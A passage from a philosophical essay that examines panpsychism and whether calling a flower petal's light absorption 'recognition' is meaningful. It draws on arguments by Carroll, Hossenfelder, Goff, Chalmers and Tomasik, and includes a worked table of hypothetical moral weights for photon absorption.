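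Rucker has a point, because scientists have learned a lot by arguing distinctions away. Most astronomers once thought the heavens and the earth obeyed different laws. Newton showed that the force that makes an apple fall also keeps the Moon in its orbit. But he could also calculate how the two cases compared. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the earth as the apple is, so it accelerates towards the earth about 1/3,600 as much. Rucker's proof gives no comparable result for people and rocks.

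Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a related doubt in section 390 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He asks whether someone could imagine a stone's being conscious and, if so, why that shouldn't merely prove that "such image-mongery is of no interest to us". Zadeh, in *The Conscious Universe*, quotes those words as a flat dismissal of panpsychism, though Wittgenstein put them as a question. Elsewhere in the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein finds it hard to see how anyone would get the idea that a stone is in pain, but has no such difficulty with a wriggling fly. Similarly, people have a use for "recognise" when a bee returns to the kind of flower that had nectar, but imagining that a petal silently recognises the light doesn't change anything else they would say about the petal.

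A panpsychist can fairly answer that a word can apply to everything and still be informative. Everything in a petal has energy, and saying so is informative because energy comes in amounts and has consequences. A blue photon carries about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules and a red one about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹. A pigment molecule that absorbs the blue photon gains that much energy and must later pass on the same amount, so a chemist can work out how much the petal will warm up.

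A universal claim can rule something out. "Everything has experience" excludes a universe physically like ours in which nothing feels anything. People can understand from their own case what that would mean, even if nobody could check which universe they are in. But if "recognition" means only a change that depends on its cause, then "everything recognises" excludes only a universe in which nothing affects anything else, and nobody thought ours was like that.

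Recognition in the ordinary sense can be measured and supports predictions. Its accuracy can be scored, as when a transparent block sent 95.8% of handwritten digits to the right place. A pigment molecule has no accuracy score because nothing it does counts as a wrong answer. Someone who learns that a phone recognises its owner's face can predict that it will probably unlock when she wears new glasses, and that her identical twin might be able to unlock it too. Saying that a pigment molecule recognises blue light supports no prediction except that it absorbs blue light.

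According to Zadeh, the philosopher Karl Popper called panpsychism both "trivial" and "grossly misleading". A claim can be both if people mistake it for a bolder one. Anyone told that flowers recognise light will probably imagine something more like the way a bee recognises things.

### Carroll and Hossenfelder on particles with feelings

One objection is that adding mind to matter doesn't help anyone predict or understand anything better. In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll develops this objection into an argument against every view that makes mind a basic ingredient of the world.

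Carroll starts from the "Core Theory", which covers the known particles and forces, including gravity where it is weak. Experiments have confirmed it for interactions that transfer up to 10¹¹ electronvolts of energy. The chemical reactions in living things involve less than 100 electronvolts, and the blue photon that a marigold absorbs carries about 2.8 electronvolts. The theory would fail inside a flower or a brain only if physicists were wrong about its range by a factor of more than a billion. Carroll concludes that anyone who adds mental properties to matter must either change this very successful theory or accept that the new properties don't affect what matter does.

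He shows what a change might look like. In quantum physics, each possible outcome a has a number called its amplitude, ψₐ, and the probability of the outcome is

p(a) = |ψₐ|²

If how the light felt to a molecule also influenced whether the molecule absorbed it, the rule would have to be something like

p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ)

where Mₐ stands for the mental property. Carroll calls this a "wild modification" of physics. He doesn't say it's impossible, but he wants its defenders to specify f, explain how M changes over time, and show that the new rule fits existing experiments. Whitehead would need something of this kind if an event in a petal really decides something beyond the chances that physicists calculate. It would be an extraordinary discovery, and experimenters could look for it by checking whether petals absorb more or less light than the usual formula predicts.

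The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder made a shorter argument in *Electrons don’t think* (2019). She assumes that a conscious particle must at least be able to change, because "It's hard to have an inner life with only one thought." The number of particles a collision produces depends on how many variants of the particle exist. An electron has two spin states. If it could also be happy or sad, to use Carroll's labels, there would be four variants, and some collisions would produce more electrons than they do.

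This is a good argument against electrons with changing moods, but not against electrons with a single simple experience that never changes. Goff, in *Putting Consciousness First*, sees nothing incoherent in such a mind. The argument doesn't apply directly to pigment molecules either, because they do have many internal states, which chemists already know about and use to explain the petal's colour.

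The other option is that mental properties don't change how matter behaves. Carroll calls this "passive mentalism" and asks readers to imagine a universe that is physically the same as ours but has no experience. A copy of Carroll would write the same paper there, and a copy of Goff would write the same book in defence of panpsychism. Both would sincerely say that they saw red. Carroll argues that if experience makes no difference to what people say, what we say about our own experience is no evidence that we have any. In *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, he writes that theorists of consciousness increasingly choose passive mentalism because they see how hard it is to change the physics.

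### What the chess pieces are made of

Goff rejects Carroll's choice. He thinks an electron's charge is itself a form of experience, not a separate property that experience accompanies, so when charged particles attract or repel one another, experience does the attracting and repelling. In his view, physicists describe what this experience does without knowing that it is experience. He compares them to people who play chess without knowing what the pieces are made of. *What physicists get wrong about consciousness* (Goff, 2021) therefore presents panpsychism as an interpretation of physics, not a competing scientific theory.

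Goff and Hossenfelder had already argued about this in the comments under her post. Hossenfelder said that if Goff was only renaming spin "consciousness", his view was ordinary particle physics, not panpsychism, and that if he meant panpsychism to have any consequences, it was false. Goff replied that physics describes what spin does but not what it is.

Hossenfelder is right that this kind of panpsychism makes no new predictions about particles, but that doesn't mean Goff has only renamed something. Physicists disagree about what a quantum state is. Some think all the possible outcomes of a measurement happen in different branches of the universe, and others think hidden particles always have definite positions. The two sides expect the same experimental results but have very different beliefs about what exists.

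In *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll* (2021), Goff reports that Carroll later conceded part of his point, accepting that if panpsychism is true, consciousness underlies human behaviour as hardware underlies what a computer does. But Carroll denied that the behaviour could be credited to consciousness, because different hardware could do the same job. Goff answered that although Microsoft Word can run on a desktop or a laptop, the laptop's hardware still does something when Word runs on it.

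A reader of Goff's post defended Carroll with one of Carroll's own examples. An iron chair and a wooden chair can both hold up a cup of coffee. In the first chair the iron holds up the cup, but a good explanation of why chairs hold up cups wouldn't mention iron. Both sides seem to be right. Experience might likewise be responsible for everything a petal does, and botanists could still explain petals perfectly well without mentioning it.

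Goff also takes seriously a form of panpsychism that would make predictions, in which complex things such as brains have powers of their own. If it were true, someone who knew everything about the particles in Goff's brain would still wrongly predict some of their later positions. He thinks the question is open because neuroscientists know so little about how the brain works; a single point in a brain scan covers about 5.5 million neurons. This gap in knowledge doesn't support the same claim about the pigment molecule, because chemists can measure its response to light directly.

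Goff's defence works for experience but not for recognition, because recognition is something a system does. Similarly, whether a bishop gives check in chess depends on where the pieces stand and how bishops move, not on what the bishop is made of.

The philosopher Colin McGinn has been harsher about panpsychism in general. In a reply to Strawson, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he calls it "a complete myth, a comfortable piece of utter balderdash". He gave a more useful criticism in *The Mysterious Flame* (1999). He finds panpsychism absurd if it means that particles literally have thoughts and feelings. If it means only that matter has some property that accounts for consciousness, he agrees, but objects that this doesn't identify the property. Goff avoids the second problem because he says the property is experience.

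A defender of the flower claim might retreat to something like McGinn's second version and say that absorbing light is an ingredient of recognition. This is true, because a bee couldn't recognise a flower if the pigments in its eyes didn't absorb light. But flour is an ingredient of cake without being a simple kind of cake, and absorbing light can likewise be an ingredient of recognition without being a simple kind of recognition.

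### Doing without the word

Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* offers a way to find out whether people disagree about the world or only about a word. It begins with a story from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

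Chalmers's test is to stop using the disputed word and look for a remaining disagreement that was part of the original one. If two people disagree about whether someone is a murderer, they can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he used the knife. If they disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, it's much harder to find anything else they disagree about.

Suppose Ann says that a petal recognises light and Ben says that it doesn't. Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own label:

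- Recognition₁ is changing in a way that depends on what arrives.
- Recognition₂ is classifying what arrives, in a way that could be mistaken.

If Ann and Ben agree that the petal does the first and not the second, their dispute was only about the word "recognition". If Ann thinks the pigment can mistake red light for blue, they have a real disagreement, and she needs to explain what would make the molecule's response a mistake. If she means that the molecule feels something when the photon arrives, their disagreement is also real, but it's about experience, and they could have had it without mentioning recognition.

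The test can also show that people who use the same words disagree. Goff and Tomasik would both say that an electron is conscious. Goff means that there is something it is like to be an electron, and that a complete physical description would leave this out. Tomasik thinks such a description would leave nothing out. He argues that if a particle's supposed inner nature affected what the particle did, physicists would already have included it, and if it didn't, nobody would need it to explain anything. He thinks panpsychism is always an attribution we make, which is why he calls it poetry.

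Tomasik has hardly any factual disagreement with a neuroscientist who denies that electrons are conscious. Both believe that brains broadcast signals, store memories and control speech, and that electrons do none of these things. They may disagree about whether an electron's behaviour is similar enough to a brain's to be called "conscious", but the answer depends on what they want the word for. Tomasik and Goff are both panpsychists, but they disagree about what exists.

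Whitehead is more like Goff. Without the words "prehension" and "feeling", he could still say that an event in the petal takes up the light in some way from the inside, which most physicalists would deny. He would also still say that the event has something left to decide. Rucker is harder to place. He makes a factual claim, probably a false one, that every rock performs a universal computation, but his reply to Russell suggests that he cared less about the facts than about getting people to see rocks differently.

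Chalmers's test has a limit, because some concepts may be so basic that people can't restate a dispute without them. If two people agree about everything a mouse's brain does but disagree about whether the mouse is conscious, they may have no simpler words for their disagreement. Chalmers thinks it can still be a real one. Daniel Dennett thinks that once people have settled what the mouse can detect, remember and report, any further question about its consciousness is empty. If Dennett is right, even Goff's disagreement with physicalists has no real content. The test can't settle this, because Chalmers and Dennett disagree about when people can conclude that nothing real is left to dispute.

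"Recognise" doesn't seem to be basic in this way. People can describe how a bee recognises a flower in terms of sorting, remembering, choosing and correcting errors. If Ann and Ben agree about which of these the petal does, and about whether anything in it has experience, it's hard to think of a further fact about recognition that they could have missed.

Chalmers adds that a dispute about a word can still matter. Whether an act counts as torture affects how people treat it, even if everyone agrees about what happened. The word "recognise" can also affect how people treat things, since they tend to respect something more if they think it recognises them. Chemists can talk about molecular recognition without causing much confusion, because other chemists know the term doesn't imply a mind. A poet or a campaigner who says that flowers recognise light may want readers to think that flowers have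 minds.

### How much to care

Tomasik openly connects his use of "conscious" to ethics. He proposes that we call a process conscious to the degree that we feel moral concern about it. He answers the steering-wheel objection the same way. If driving mattered morally, he says, we would decide how much a steering wheel mattered by itself and set its "drive-ness" at that value.

People usually want to know whether an animal is in pain in order to decide how much to care. Tomasik's proposal gets this backwards by making the degree of consciousness depend on how much we care. Until the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they thought babies hardly felt pain. On Tomasik's proposal, it's difficult to say that they were mistaken, because their low concern would have determined how conscious the babies were. Tomasik could reply that the surgeons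 would have cared more if they had known more about babies' brains, but then the degree of consciousness would depend mostly on the facts about the brains.

His proposal also makes the steering-wheel objection stronger. If the amount of drive-ness in a steering wheel only measures how much people care about steering wheels, then we learn nothing about steering wheels from it. The same would be true of the amount of recognition in a petal.

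In a separate essay, *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics?*, Tomasik considers whether events as small as the movements of atoms could together deserve a lot of moral weight. He writes that he was sceptical at first but came to accept the idea. His reasoning multiplies a very small number by a very large one, so the result for a petal depends heavily on the numbers chosen.

A one-square-centimetre petal in bright sunlight might absorb about 10¹⁶ photons a second. Suppose each absorption involves a tiny amount of suffering, measured on a scale where one second of a bee's pain counts as 1.

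| Weight of one absorption | Petal's total for one second |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,000,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 |
| 10⁻²² | 0.000001 |
| 0 | 0 |

With the first weight, one petal in the sun is as bad as a million bees in pain, so shading flower beds should be an urgent moral cause. With the third, a field of a million petals is only as bad as one bee in pain. All the weights above zero are far too small for anyone to have a reliable intuition about them, and no experiment could help to choose between them.

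The problem remains even for someone who is nearly certain that the weight is zero. If they give a 99% chance to zero and a 1% chance to 10⁻¹⁰, they still get an average total of 10,000. The answer depends almost entirely on the largest weight they take seriously. There is also no reason to think that absorbing a photon would be unpleasant rather than pleasant or neutral, so even the direction of the effect is a guess.

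Tomasik can avoid the first result in a way that Goff can't. If the weight only expresses how much people care, anyone who finds that result absurd can choose a smaller weight without getting any fact wrong. Tomasik says that our concern can fall very steeply from animals to simpler things. But this also means that the calculation can't show anyone that they ought to care more about petals, because they had to decide how much to care before they could start it.

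### Rivers, cities and flower beds

Other panpsychists expect their view to change how people treat nature. Tomasik quotes David Skrbina, who says seeing mind in animals, plants, rocks and rivers has definite ethical implications and could help with environmental problems. Tomasik also quotes the philosopher Freya Mathews, who thinks conserving energy isn't enough and people should let the planet's energies "follow their own contours of flow". She wants developers to work with what is already in a place rather than demolish and replace it.

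Tomasik doubts that any of this follows. He would give the welfare of a whole ecosystem no more weight than that of perhaps 10 or 100 individual animals. He also asks how anyone could know what the earth wants. A forest's regrowth after people cut it down may not be a sign of resistance, since hair also grows back and most people are happy to have theirs cut. If ecosystems do have feelings, they might feel frustrated, and it could be kinder to have fewer ecosystems. If everything has some kind of mind, so do motorways and factories, and a panpsychist needs a further reason to prefer a river to them.

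These objections work against the inference from "it has a mind" to "leave it alone". Panpsychism could still have a practical effect, because a belief can change people's attitudes even when it doesn't logically require them to change. Zadeh writes that panpsychism "re-enchants the world", and he reports Jean Piaget's finding from 1929 that children between two and four tend to attribute consciousness to everything around them. He suggests that it isn't strange at that age to think a flower might feel the sunlight and even enjoy it. An adult who came to believe this again might well take better care of the garden. But Tomasik warns that people often feel peaceful when they imagine a conscious universe and then assume that the universe feels peaceful too.

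The number of interactions is a particularly poor guide to what anyone should do. Tomasik makes a similar point about energy. If the amount of feeling in the world were proportional to mass and energy, nobody could change it, because the total is conserved. He rejects that idea because a stick of butter contains enough energy to power a person for several hours but doesn't seem to feel nearly as much. If every absorbed photon counted equally as an act of recognition, dark, bare soil would do more recognising than a bed of marigolds, because it absorbs more of the light that strikes it. Picking a flower would then increase the amount of recognition, since most of the light that would have struck its petals would strike the ground instead.
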